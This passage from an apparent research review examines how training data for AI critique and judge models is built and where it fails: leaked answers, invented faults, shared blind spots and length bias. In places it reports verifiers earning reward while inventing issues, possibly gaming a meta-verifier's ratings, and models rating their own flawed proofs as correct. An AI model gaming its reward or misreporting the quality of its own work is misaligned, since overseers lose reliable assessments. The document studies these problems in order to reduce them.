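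Trained on 197,000 examples, their model reached an average F1 of 59.1 on *ProcessBench*, slightly above the 56.5 of a model trained on human labels. But it raised more false alarms. On OlympiadBench, it approved 47.8% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-label model.

Another approach is to count a successful rollout as a failure if it explicitly revises the step under test. Xie, Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge model to identify these rollouts. Agreement with human labels rose to between 67% and 69%, and the F1 of a model trained on the labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Replacing labels with the trained model's predictions where the two strongly disagreed raised F1 to 57.4.

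The same check, applied to branches, could reject a reference path that goes back and corrects the discount. It would miss a path that uses the right number without noting the correction, or one whose errors cancel out.

Requiring two labelling methods to agree removes more of the noise. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if rollouts and the judge model identified the same step as the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, and a model trained on these did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger dataset, cut from 3 million to 1.5 million examples, had an F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judge itself.

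This is the strongest result among the remedies, but the method has drawbacks for critique data. It requires a much larger model, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. It probably also discards many of the harder errors, since the judge and the rollouts are most likely to disagree on those. The two can also agree on a wrong label, for instance when the judge misses a mistake that the rollouts correct.

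Checking each step separately doesn't depend on the branch point, so it can catch errors in the shared prefix and in the reference path, but its accuracy depends on the checker. The 72-billion-parameter judge located 62.8% of first errors on GSM8K but only 36.6% on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, located 74.8% on Omni-MATH, so stronger checkers can find many more of these errors. However, a checker that reliably finds errors by itself makes a second branch much less necessary for comparison.

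Step checks can also expose a wrong answer key. If a judge finds no error in a solution that the key marks as wrong, a program can set the problem aside, much as Zheng and colleagues discarded such solutions from their benchmark. The judge should check the steps before it sees the key, since a wrong answer can mislead it, as happened with the models that Yeadon and colleagues tested.

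## What biases does the annotator model add?

Even when a branch point marks the error correctly, the annotator model has to describe it. The model may reveal the right answer, invent a fault, or overlook a mistake it would make itself. The critic then learns these biases from the training data.

### Critiques that reveal the answer

*MMC*'s prompt forbids the annotator from revealing the right answer. Liu and colleagues fault Critic-V's critic for revealing it, and write that their own critic finds errors "without providing the final answer directly".

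Their published examples contradict this. One question is where a function reaches its local maximum, and the actor answers 2 based on the graph. The critic's feedback is that the maximum "should be at x = 3 based on the graph", and the actor changes its answer to 3. Another question is when spending per student in Jamaica rose most. The actor answers 2008–2009, and the critic corrects this to 2004–2005. After the actor changes its answer to those years, the critic's next feedback is to give a specific year, and the actor answers 2005.

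These critiques come from the trained critic, so they don't show how many of the training critiques leak the answer. The ban on giving the answer also appears only in the annotator's prompt. The critic's prompt calls for a clear and concise critique.

The filter probably raises the share of critiques that leak the answer. It keeps a critique if at least three of ten rewrites are right, and copying an answer is easier than redoing a calculation. Suppose 10% of the annotator's critiques contain the answer and nearly all of those pass. If each rewrite based on the other critiques has a 30% chance of being right, 62% of those critiques pass, and leaks make up 15% of the filtered data. On a hard problem, where that chance is 10%, only 7% of the others pass, and leaks make up 61%.

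A critic that names the right answer at test time has worked it out without an answer key, so the gain in accuracy is real. But the critic is acting as a second solver, and the actor may also copy its wrong answers. The training data add another problem because the annotator can read $33 in the reference path, while the critic sees only the failed solution. The critique "the total should be $33" therefore trains the critic to state a number without the calculation behind it.

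*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests what a model learns from an answer without an explanation. In its method, CriticOPD, a teacher model lists the errors in a smaller student model's failed solution. The student rewrites everything after the last error, then trains on the rewrite without seeing the critique. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, grouped by what the student read before rewriting.

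| Text given to the student | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Critique and right answer | 54.57 |
| Critique alone | 53.72 |
| A fixed request to check the reasoning and redo it | 53.11 |
| Right answer alone | 48.67 |

Giving the student only the right answer produced the worst result, below the 50.08% from the same kind of training without rewrites. This is likely because the student reached the given answer without correcting its derivation. The experiment trained a solver, so the result might differ for a critic.

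The critique alone beat the fixed request by only 0.61 points, and repeated runs vary by about 0.5. The fixed request still benefited partly from the teacher, which had located the last error and so determined where the rewrite began.

One version of CriticOPD checks for leakage by deleting a listed error if its text contains the known answer and the student's solution doesn't. This would catch "$33" in a critique of the $34 solution, but it would miss "add 3 to 30" and the correction to z + 4 = 7 in *MMC*'s geometry example.

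A judge model can catch such hints. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), the judge received the correct solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply. It flagged leaks in at most 5% of replies, and in fewer when the teacher was given neither the answer nor a solution. The judge counted only information that "trivially helped the student solve the problem", so a broader definition of a leak would give a higher rate.

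For questions with images, a more direct test would be to give a model the question and the critique without the image. If the model can still answer 3 to the question about the graph, the critique has given the answer away. The same test would catch z + 4 = 7. For text problems, the test needs a model too weak to solve them alone, because a good critique can help a capable model without giving the answer away.

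Developers could then compare a critic trained with the leaking critiques to one trained without them. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) similarly compares results with and without leaking feedback to learners. Its main conclusion held without that feedback, but two of five significant differences between feedback types disappeared.

### Faults that the annotator expects to find

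*MMC*'s annotator is told which path ends better before it looks for a fault. It can answer "No corrections needed.", but the prompt strongly suggests that there is a mistake. Suppose the reference path calculates a 10% tax on $30 and adds it, while the failed path multiplies 30 by 1.1 and gets 31. The annotator might object that the solution should calculate the tax separately, which rejects a valid method and misses the actual error, since 30 times 1.1 is 33.

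The filter might keep this critique, because an actor that follows the advice will calculate a tax of $3 and reach $33, even though the supposed fault isn't real. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) acknowledges that a filter that checks only the revised answer can keep critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement. The paper adds a second check against a rubric, and a critique has to pass both.

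Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in CRPS. The model that compares the two paths may misclassify a calculation mistake as a flawed strategy, or the reverse. The new solution may then avoid a good method. The researchers check the new solution's final answer, but a wrong diagnosis can still lead to a right answer.

Early evidence of invented faults comes from CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 code critic. McAleese and colleagues asked paid programmers to rate critiques for invented bugs and nitpicks. Critiques by models contained far more of both than critiques by people. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer than ChatGPT's, and people working with CriticGPT produced fewer than CriticGPT alone but more than people working alone. CriticGPT had no access to a better program, so models invent faults even without hindsight.

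Longer critiques were more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by choosing the highest-scoring of 28 critiques per program. The score included a bonus for each passage the critique commented on, so a larger bonus favoured more comments. *MMC* could have the same problem, because its limit of five faults allows four unnecessary complaints about a solution with one real error.

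Newer models still list errors that don't exist. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* used Qwen3-4B to look for errors in the opening parts of failed solutions, without giving it the right answer. A second model, which was given the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real, depending on the group of solutions. The errors counted as real include steps that only repeat or build on an earlier mistake.

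The prompt for that test already discouraged false alarms. It included instructions for the critic not to flag long methods, harmless notation or attempts that the student later abandoned, and a warning that "a wrong location is worse than none". *MMC*'s prompt has no such protection for valid alternative methods.

A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate 888 proofs written by models. They then asked eleven models to judge the proofs and compared their verdicts and explanations with the experts' annotations. The table shows results for four of the eleven models on the invalid proofs.

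| Model | Rejected (%) | Rejected with an explanation that matched the experts' (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

In about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections, its explanation didn't match the experts'. *MMC*'s annotator is told to reject the failed branch, so its only difficulty is explaining why. Its task may still be easier than GPT-5.5's, because it can compare the failed branch with a correct solution and most of its problems are simpler than university-level proofs.

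A hint can still influence a critique that doesn't mention it. For CTRL, Xie, Chen and colleagues gave the model that wrote the first critiques a hint based on test results and told it not to mention the hint. If a program failed every test, they told the model that the program was entirely wrong and suggested that the critique recommend starting over. But one misplaced character can make a program fail every test, and the critique should then point to that character. The false answers in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment misled models in much the same way.

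One remedy is to have another model check whether each fault exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first rewarded a verifier for giving proofs the same scores as experts did. The verifier could earn the full reward while inventing issues. They then had experts rate its analyses, trained a "meta-verifier" on those ratings, and changed the reward to:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

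R_format checks the layout of the response, R_score compares the verifier's score with the experts', and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. These terms are multiplied, so the reward is zero if the analysis is rated 0, even when the score is correct. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and the final ratings, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to get higher ratings without writing better analyses. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a similar check reduced invented issues from 19% to 4%.

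Another remedy is to require evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it comes with a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check. A verifier can easily check "30 × 1.1 is 33, not 31" but not "calculate the tax separately". The first critique also reveals the answer, which conflicts with the ban on leaks. A dataset could avoid this by storing the evidence in a separate field that the critic is not trained on.

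The search tree can also be used to check the annotator's critiques. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that if a flagged step really is the error, the success rate should drop once a partial solution includes it. The rate would probably stay high after "Multiply 30 by 1.1", which would show that the objection to that step is false. *MMC* already has these success rates for every node in its trees.

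### Errors that one model family misses

*MMC*'s actors, annotators and critic all come from the Qwen family, so they may overlook the same errors. If the actor always applies tax to the original price, the search finds no correct path and produces no pair. If the actor sometimes gets the tax right but can't recognise the mistake when it annotates, its critique probably won't help, and the filter will discard it. Either way, the dataset contains few examples of that error, and nobody would notice the gap from the finished data.

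Using several annotators helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose two annotators each miss 30% of errors. Together they miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss exactly the same errors.

Models can be lenient towards their own work. Shao and colleagues asked a proof generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response. The generator tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The verifier had been trained on expert scores, so self-preference may explain only part of the difference.

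Shao and colleagues then rewarded the generator for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs. Afterwards, the proofs it scored highest were much better than its average proof, according to the verifier. Leniency therefore seems correctable, but the correction depended on a verifier that had first learned from experts. The human programmers in the CriticGPT study showed the same bias, usually rating their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

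*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* gives a more hopeful result for annotators that would make the same mistakes as the actor. Its teacher model continued a student's failed solutions to problems the teacher could usually solve. The teacher succeeded 82% of the time when it started from the beginning, but 29% of the time when it continued from about seven-eighths of the way through a failed solution. Half of those failures ended in the student's own wrong answer. However, when the teacher listed errors in the student's solutions, the share that were real was almost the same whether or not it could continue the solution to a correct answer.

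A model can thus recognise an error that it would otherwise follow, which supports letting the actor annotate its own work. The result is weaker evidence about blind spots, because the teacher, the student and the judge were all Qwen3 models. The judge also examined only the errors that the teacher had listed, so an error that the teacher missed could not affect the result.

A stronger annotator from another family would probably catch more errors, but the critic might then learn the annotator's solutions along with its critiques. Liu and colleagues chose self-annotation to avoid this risk, while CRPS accepts it.

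Copying is easier to manage than blind spots because a developer can test critiques for leaked answers, while finding a blind spot requires a person or model that doesn't share it. A promising compromise is to use an annotator of about the actor's size from a different model family and test its critiques for leakage. No experiment in *MMC* tries this while keeping everything else the same. The gains with InternVL2-8B suggest that different families make many of the same mistakes, so even an annotator from another family might share some of the actor's blind spots.

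Varying the actor seems to matter less. Tang and colleagues restricted SCRIT's training solutions to those from a single model and found that this had little effect on the resulting critic. They did not vary the annotator in the same way.

### How the mix of examples shapes the critic

Every correct solution in *MMC* has the same critique, "No corrections needed." Once the critic has written "No", the rest is easy to predict, so it learns little from the text loss on these examples except when to start with that word. It gets no practice in explaining why a step is sound. This may be one reason the score head helped, since it trains the verdict directly.

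However, longer critiques of correct solutions might not add much. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), a judge model rated 10,000 critiques of wrong answers and 10,000 of right ones. It gave the top score for informativeness to 42.3% of the critiques of wrong answers and 4.2% of the critiques of right ones. *Double-Checker* (2025) uses separate prompts for right and wrong answers. For right answers, the annotator still writes an analysis, but a fixed template supplies the revision that follows.

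The balance between right and wrong solutions also affects the critic's verdicts. Liu and colleagues don't report this balance, but their filter shifts it toward right solutions by removing only critiques of wrong ones. If the search produced equal numbers of both and 62% of the critiques of wrong solutions passed, right solutions would make up 62% of the filtered data.

A critic learns how common errors are in its training data. Let w_train be the share of wrong solutions in training and w_use the share in use. If right and wrong solutions otherwise look the same in both settings, a well-fitted critic will estimate the odds that a solution is wrong as:

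estimated odds = true odds × [w_train / (1 − w_train)] / [w_use / (1 − w_use)]

Suppose 75% of the training solutions are wrong, but only 40% of the solutions the critic judges in use are. The critic will multiply the true odds that a solution is wrong by 4.5, so it will rate a 50% chance of error as 82%. A developer can offset this by adjusting the score threshold γ, but that wouldn't change the written critiques, which may still contain objections to sound steps.

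Researchers give different advice about the balance of good and bad solutions. Tang and colleagues got better results with 25% good and 75% bad solutions than with the reverse, and they argue that bad solutions train the critic to find errors. Kong and colleagues warn that too many flawed proofs can make a verifier reject valid ones. They had models repair flawed proofs, which added about 1,200 valid proofs to their roughly 2,000 expert annotations.

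The best balance depends on whether false alarms or missed errors do more harm. *MMC*'s critic seems too lenient, judging by the wrong answers it accepted on MathVista. This could be because its training data contained too many right solutions, or because it fails to detect some errors.

*MMC* also leaves out most multiple-choice and true/false questions. This is sensible, because a critique of a wrong true/false answer reveals the right one even if it contains no explanation. On a question with four options, rejecting one leaves three, so an actor that guesses will be right a third of the time. A useless critique would then pass the filter 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues also removed true/false questions because models can guess the answers.

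The exclusion means the critic is trained on fewer mistakes that are specific to multiple-choice questions, such as a correct calculation followed by the wrong letter. It isn't clear that this hurts the critic. ScienceQA and MMStar both consist of multiple-choice questions, and the critic helped a great deal on ScienceQA but hardly at all on MMStar.

### Checks that a critique dataset should report

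Liu and colleagues don't report any human review of their critiques. Xi and colleagues do, and their sample of 500 implies that roughly 0.4% to 2.6% of all their critiques are low-quality, which is precise enough for most purposes. But a single quality rating doesn't distinguish leaked answers from invented faults, so a useful report would measure such problems separately.

| Measurement | Method |
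|---|---|
| Real faults | People check each fault in a random sample of critiques |
| Missed errors | People mark the errors in failed solutions before they read the critiques |
| Leaked answers | A judge model, plus a test of whether the critique alone gives the answer away |
| Effect on rewrites | Rewrites with the critique, with no critique and with a fixed request to try again |
| Annotator's influence | A model from another family annotates the same branches |
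| Composition | Numbers of right and wrong solutions by subject and question type, before and after the filter |

The reviewers need separate categories for different failures. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model review step-by-step checks of solutions and look for missed errors, false alarms, and correct labels with wrong explanations. Kong and colleagues also distinguish fatal errors from ones that a small correction can fix. Their experts read the whole proof, because the first slip is often trivial and the error that ruins the argument may come later. Reviewers of a critique dataset could use the same distinction to count how often a critique complains about notation instead of identifying the real mistake.

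A judge model can extend the review to more critiques, but it needs testing too. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* reports a test in which the judge also rated critiques from unrelated problems. These scored 1.00 and 1.18, compared with 4.26 and 4.39 for the real critiques, so the judge could at least recognise irrelevant ones. Telling a real fault from a plausible invented one is harder, and for that the judge's ratings need to agree with people's ratings of the same critiques.

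The order in which reviewers read the material also matters, because one who starts with the reference path may find the same imaginary fault as the annotator. Reviewers should mark the errors in the failed solution first, then read the critique, and look at the reference path last. Any error they find that the annotator missed is direct evidence of a blind spot. The review should include critiques the filter rejected, because such errors are most likely there.

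## What changes when the reasoning starts from an image?

If the $40 price of the shirt appears only on a tag in a photo, the actor has to read the tag before it can calculate. It can then fail by misreading the price as well as by miscalculating.

| Error | The actor writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The tag says 46. 25% of 46 is 11.50, so the sale price is 34.50. With 3.45 in tax, the total is 37.95 | The tag says 40 |
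| Inference | The tag says 40. 25% of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30. 10% of 40 is 4, so the total is 34 | The tax applies to the sale price |

A careful reader can find the fault in the second solution without the photo, but the first is consistent throughout, and only the photo shows that it is wrong. A critic for questions with images therefore has to look at the picture as well as check the steps. Branch comparison gives it practice at checking steps, but may not teach it to check them against the picture.

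### Critiques that need no picture

If one branch begins "The tag says 40" and the other "The tag says 46", and the prompt marks the first as better, the annotator can write "the solution misreads the price" from the text alone. That critique is true, and it can still be useful because the critic trains with the photo in its input and can learn to connect the misreading with the tag. But the training loss rewards the critic for using any cue that predicts the annotator's words, and cues in the text may be easier to learn than cues in the photo. The critic could learn that actors often misread small print, and so object to prices read from photos in general.

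Misreadings do more damage when they lead to the right answer. If the question were whether the shirt costs less than $40 in total, an actor that misread the tag as $46 would get $37.95 and correctly answer yes. Its rollouts would succeed, and its path might become the reference path. Another path might fail because it reads the tag correctly as $40 but adds the discount instead of subtracting it, gets $55 and answers no. An annotator that relies on the text sees $46 in the reference path and $40 in the failed one, and may write that the price on the tag is $46. If the actor accepts this and happens to subtract the discount on its next attempt, it answers yes and the false critique can pass the filter.

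*MMC* leaves out most true/false questions, which reduces this risk. Chart questions carry a milder form of it, because an actor can misread the height of every bar and still name the tallest one. Actors also tend to read the image before they calculate, so a misreading often falls in the shared prefix, where comparing the endings can't reveal it.

Liu and colleagues publish an example of each kind of error. Their perception example is the question about a function's local maximum. After the critic names 3, the actor's new solution repeats the original almost word for word, except that the graph now crosses the axis at 3 instead of 2. The text would be the same whether the actor looked at the graph again or worked backwards from the critique to a matching description.

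In the other example, meant to show a reasoning error, the critic corrects z + 4 = 8 to z + 4 = 7. The 7 doesn't appear in the text of the question, so it presumably comes from the diagram. The actor drew a wrong conclusion about which lengths are equal and also overlooked a label. Many real mistakes probably combine errors in reasoning and in reading the image in this way.

### An ignored critique and a missed cell

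Liu and colleagues also describe two cases in which their method fails. The first is the geometry problem in which the actor mixes up two sides of a triangle and still gets the answer wrong after a correct critique. Liu and colleagues blame the actor's limited ability to follow instructions, but its vision is another possible cause. An actor can check a critique about sales tax against the written question, but to use a critique about a triangle, it has to find the right side in the same picture it misread.

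In the second case, the actor adds up the cells on two diagonals of a grid but double-counts the cell where they cross, and the critic misses the error. In a five-by-five grid, the diagonals cover 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 cells, while in a four-by-four grid they share no cell and cover 8. To catch the error, the critic has to identify the shared cell and then detect that the sum counts it twice.

An annotator would easily spot this error, because the reference path would subtract a cell and the failed path wouldn't. The critic has only the failed path, which looks like ordinary addition. So a critique that takes little skill to write can still describe an error that is hard to find without the reference path.

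Liu and colleagues don't report how often either failure occurs. Their critic accepted many wrong answers on MathVista, which suggests that missed errors are common but doesn't show how many were misreadings.

### Planting false details about a picture

To give a critic practice at looking, a developer can plant false claims about an image. Zhang and colleagues did this for Critic-V, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025:

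1. GPT-4o inserts one to five false details into a correct answer about an image.
2. Three vision-language models (GLM-4V-9B, GPT-4o mini and MiniCPM-V) each write a critique that points out the false details.
3. A program scores the critiques and ranks them.
4. Qwen2-VL-7B trains on pairs of better and worse critiques, using DPO.

The score combines a count of correctly identified details with a rating from GPT-4o:

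Score = J + α × (GPT-4o's rating)

J = |G ∩ C| / |G ∪ C|

G is the set of details that GPT-4o inserted, C is the set that the critique lists, and α sets the weight of the rating. J, the Jaccard index, is the number of details that G and C share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

One image shows a man and his dog sharing a meal at a small table. GPT-4o's false version has a gourmet meal, a robot waiter and dogs treated as VIP guests. If these count as three details, a critique that lists all of them gets a J of 1. A critique that lists only the waiter and the meal gets 2/3, and one that lists all three plus an invented fault gets 3/4. The index penalises an invented fault, but here less than a missed detail.

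GPT-4o records what it changed, so these labels don't depend on anyone comparing two solutions. But a model can reject a robot waiter as implausible without looking at the photo. An actor's own misreadings, such as reading 40 as 46, are usually more believable.

The dataset has 29,012 question-answer pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested the critic with three actors on eight benchmarks, and accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. The table gives the percent accuracy on five of the benchmarks without and with the critic.

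| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 70.1 → 74.9 | 58.1 → 62.1 | 50.7 → 63.5 |
| MMStar | 60.7 → 56.2 | 37.1 → 41.4 | 32.2 → 38.4 |
| SEEDBench | 74.7 → 76.5 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 65.6 → 70.1 |
| MMT-Bench | 60.4 → 62.0 | 46.5 → 53.6 | 36.0 → 47.4 |
| MathVista | 61.4 → 73.2 | 35.3 → 53.1 | 37.8 → 53.1 |

Over all eight benchmarks, the average gain was 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 6.9 for DeepSeek-VL-7B and 8.1 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The critic started as Qwen2-VL-7B, which is much stronger than the other two, so those two may have gained partly by adopting its answers. In one published example, LLaVA names Portland as the capital of Oregon and the critic replies that it is Salem, which gives away the answer and has nothing to do with a picture.

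Training the critic helped more on MMT-Bench than on MMBench. On MMT-Bench, critiques from the untrained model lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 57.8%, while those from the trained critic raised it to 62.0%. On MMBench, the untrained model's critiques added 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the trained critic's.

Oddly, a critic trained on false claims about pictures helped most with mathematics, with all three actors making their largest gain on MathVista. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the gain on SEEDBench was small, and accuracy on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell. *MMC*'s critic also barely helped this actor on MMStar. Both critics may work mainly by solving the problem again, and much less by re-examining the picture.

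### When the model's own judgement guides the search

Pictures can also make a tree search less reliable. In *MM-Verify*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) first tried a search in which a model repeatedly reflects on and improves its answers, which had worked for text-only mathematics. They compared it on MathVista with a majority vote and with their own trained verifier, a model that checks finished solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

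| Actor | Plain tree search | Majority vote | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 35.8 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 54.9 | 51.1 | 55.4 |

The search performed worse than a simple vote with two of the three actors. Sun and colleagues conclude that multimodal models often fail to produce reliable rewards. They attribute this to hallucinations, which they consider far more common in multimodal models than in text-only ones.

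The plain search beat the vote on geometry with all three actors, by 4.8 to 8.7 points. Its worst result was on word problems, where Llama scored 16.1% with the search and 48.9% with the vote. This complicates the explanation that misread pictures were the main cause, since the search should then have done poorly on geometry too. However, many geometry questions also state the important lengths in words.

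Sun and colleagues replaced the reward with the share of rollouts that reach the known answer. *MMC* calculates its node values in the same way, so it already avoids the problem of a model misjudging its own work. But this share doesn't reveal a misreading that doesn't change the answer. Sun and colleagues used the new reward to generate training data and report no accuracy for a search that uses it, so the comparison in the table doesn't test the replacement.

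GPT-4o first checked the solutions from the search, step by step. Qwen2-VL-7B was trained as the verifier on the checks whose verdict agreed with the known answer, and it then wrote more checks for a second round of training. On MathVista, the final verifier beat the vote by 2.7 points when choosing among four solutions from Qwen2-VL-7B. With twelve solutions, its lead shrank to 1.2 points (64.1% against 62.9%). Qwen2-VL-72B, which is ten times as large, reached only 55.7% without this training when judging the same twelve.

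### Search data against length bias

A judge model chooses the better of two answers, and it can be swayed by how long they are. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, use search trees to counter this. In their method, Judge-MCTS, Qwen2.5-VL-7B explores each problem, and a program sorts the finished solutions by length and correctness. It then builds four kinds of pairs:

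| Better solution | Worse solution | What a preference for length would do |
|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | Short and wrong | Little |
| Long and correct | Long and wrong | Little |
| Short and correct | Long and wrong | Mislead the judge |
| Long and correct | Short and wrong | Help the judge |

If the last two kinds of pair are equally common, a judge that uses only length gets half of them right, so it has to learn something else to do better. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs of each kind they made. The two solutions in a pair also don't have to share a prefix, and the judge learns to give a verdict without a written critique.

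They added 13,000 of these pairs to about 142,000 existing ones and trained several judges with and without the new pairs. To test the judges, they built M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of 3,712 pairs. It covers ordinary comparisons between right and wrong solutions, comparisons between solutions of very different lengths, and solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed process.

For six starting models, training with the search pairs raised the overall score by 4.0 to 12.4 points over training on the existing pairs alone. The scores on the length tests are less encouraging, as the table shows for Qwen3-VL-4B, in percent. The bare answers in the third column contain little more than the right result.

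| Training | Short correct against long wrong | Long correct against short wrong | Bare correct answer against wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 40.3 | 3.5 |
| Existing pairs | 97.9 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Existing and search pairs | 96.6 | 16.0 | 25.8 |
| Existing pairs, then reinforcement learning with both | 80.3 | 41.9 | 32.4 |

Training on the existing pairs made the judge choose the shorter solution almost every time, and the search pairs corrected this only slightly. Reinforcement learning corrected most of this bias, but the average of the first two columns ended only 2.5 points above the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning without the search pairs, so the table can't show how much of that improvement came from the pairs.

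The length score is also flawed because a judge that always picked the shorter text would get about 80%. The published percentages imply that 960 of the 1,610 pairs contain a bare correct answer and a longer wrong solution, and that the correct solution is the shorter one in another 325. The best model scored 46.0%. A higher score on this part can reflect a new preference for short answers as easily as a weaker preference for length.

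The bare answers are also an unusually hard test, because Chen and colleagues used them for questions that none of their solution-writing models had solved with correct reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the bare answer 23.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 chose it 4.4% of the time. A judge that can't solve the problem has some reason to prefer an answer that comes with an argument, even if the argument is wrong.

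Judges are less accurate at comparing two solutions when the same model wrote both. On short solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.6% of the time when one model wrote both and 87.2% when two models did. This matters for branches because continuations from one actor have the same style, so a critic can't rely on style to compare them. The search pairs raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 56.8% to 62.9% on short solutions written by a single model.

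Outside M-JudgeBench, the search pairs made little difference. On VL-RewardBench, an earlier test of multimodal judges, three of the six models improved and three got slightly worse. On the flawed-process part of M-JudgeBench, four of the six got worse. This decline is unsurprising because each search pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, so the models get no practice judging bad reasoning behind a right answer.

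### How well do models criticise answers about images?

M-JudgeBench tests only the choices models make, while *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also scores their written critiques. It contains 4,471 model responses to questions from more than 500 tasks, most of which involve images. GPT-4o, given the correct answers, wrote a reference critique for each response. GPT-4.1 then scored every model's critique against the reference, which counts as 8 out of 10.

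The table shows how often some of the models correctly judged a response, the average score of their critiques, and their average score when they had to help correct a poor or middling response.

| Model | Right verdict (%) | Critique | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | 90.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
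| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 4.8 | – |

Correction looks harder than critique, though part of the drop may come from which responses were chosen. Middling responses also received the worst ordinary critiques, perhaps because their faults are less obvious.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged more than three quarters of the responses correctly but had the lowest critique score of the 18 models tested. It is also one of the two models that wrote *MMC*'s critiques. It had a correct solution to compare against when writing them, which should help a great deal, but its low critique score is a reason to check those critiques by hand.

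The scores depend partly on how long the critique is. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 8.2 and the larger 72B version 6.9, although their verdicts were almost equally accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that the smaller model wrote longer critiques and that GPT-4.1 tends to give longer ones higher scores. *MMC*'s critic writes only a sentence or two, so it would probably score badly even when it identifies the right fault.

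They also changed the annotator and the judge for five of the models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the references and GPT-4.1 still judged, the ranking stayed the same. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini swapped places, putting o4-mini ahead. This slightly eases the concern that judges favour models from their own family. These checks support the ranking more than the scores, because two judges can agree on the order and still disagree about how good a critique is. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

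Training a model to judge can also make it better at solving problems. The critic in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to pick the better of two answers, beat the original model by an average of 5.7% across 26 visual benchmarks. This fits the suspicion that critics help partly by solving the problem themselves, so a better score after critic training is weak evidence that the model has learned to find faults in someone else's work.

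### Does the critic look at the picture?

M-JudgeBench's section on perception errors seems to answer this question. Chen and colleagues had a model change one visual detail in a correct solution without changing its final answer, then tested whether judges chose the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 99.2% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 93.5%.

These scores probably overstate how well the judges read images. In one published example, about a family tree with an inherited disease, the altered solution describes an affected daughter as a son, but a later step still calls her female and uses that to rule out one type of inheritance. A judge can catch this contradiction without looking at the family tree. An altered detail that stays consistent throughout the solution, like the $46 price, would be a better test.

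The categories also overlap. In one example labelled as a logical error, the altered text describes a membrane in a picture of a cell as folded inward, which is at least partly a claim about the image.

Even with such clues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the original in only 54.8% of the perception cases, barely above chance. An annotator this weak may rely heavily on *MMC*'s note that one ending is better, which it can use without looking at the image.

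Removing the image is the simplest check of whether a critic uses it. If the critic finds nearly as many misreadings without the photo, it is relying on the text. Swapping the image is more revealing. If a $46 tag replaces the original, the solution that ends in $37.95 becomes correct. A critic that uses the photo should then accept that solution and object to $33 instead. Liu, Sun, Chen and their colleagues report neither test for their models.

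Dataset builders could also separate misreadings from reasoning errors before anyone writes a critique. For another part of *MM-Verify*, Sun and colleagues gave a text-only model written descriptions of geometric diagrams and used its solutions to train a vision-language model. Similar descriptions could help sort failed branches. If the actor keeps failing from the photo but succeeds once it has an accurate description of the tag, it probably misread the tag. If it still adds 10% of $40, the mistake is in the reasoning. This method requires extra rollouts and reliable descriptions, and the descriptions are easiest to get for diagrams and charts drawn by a program.
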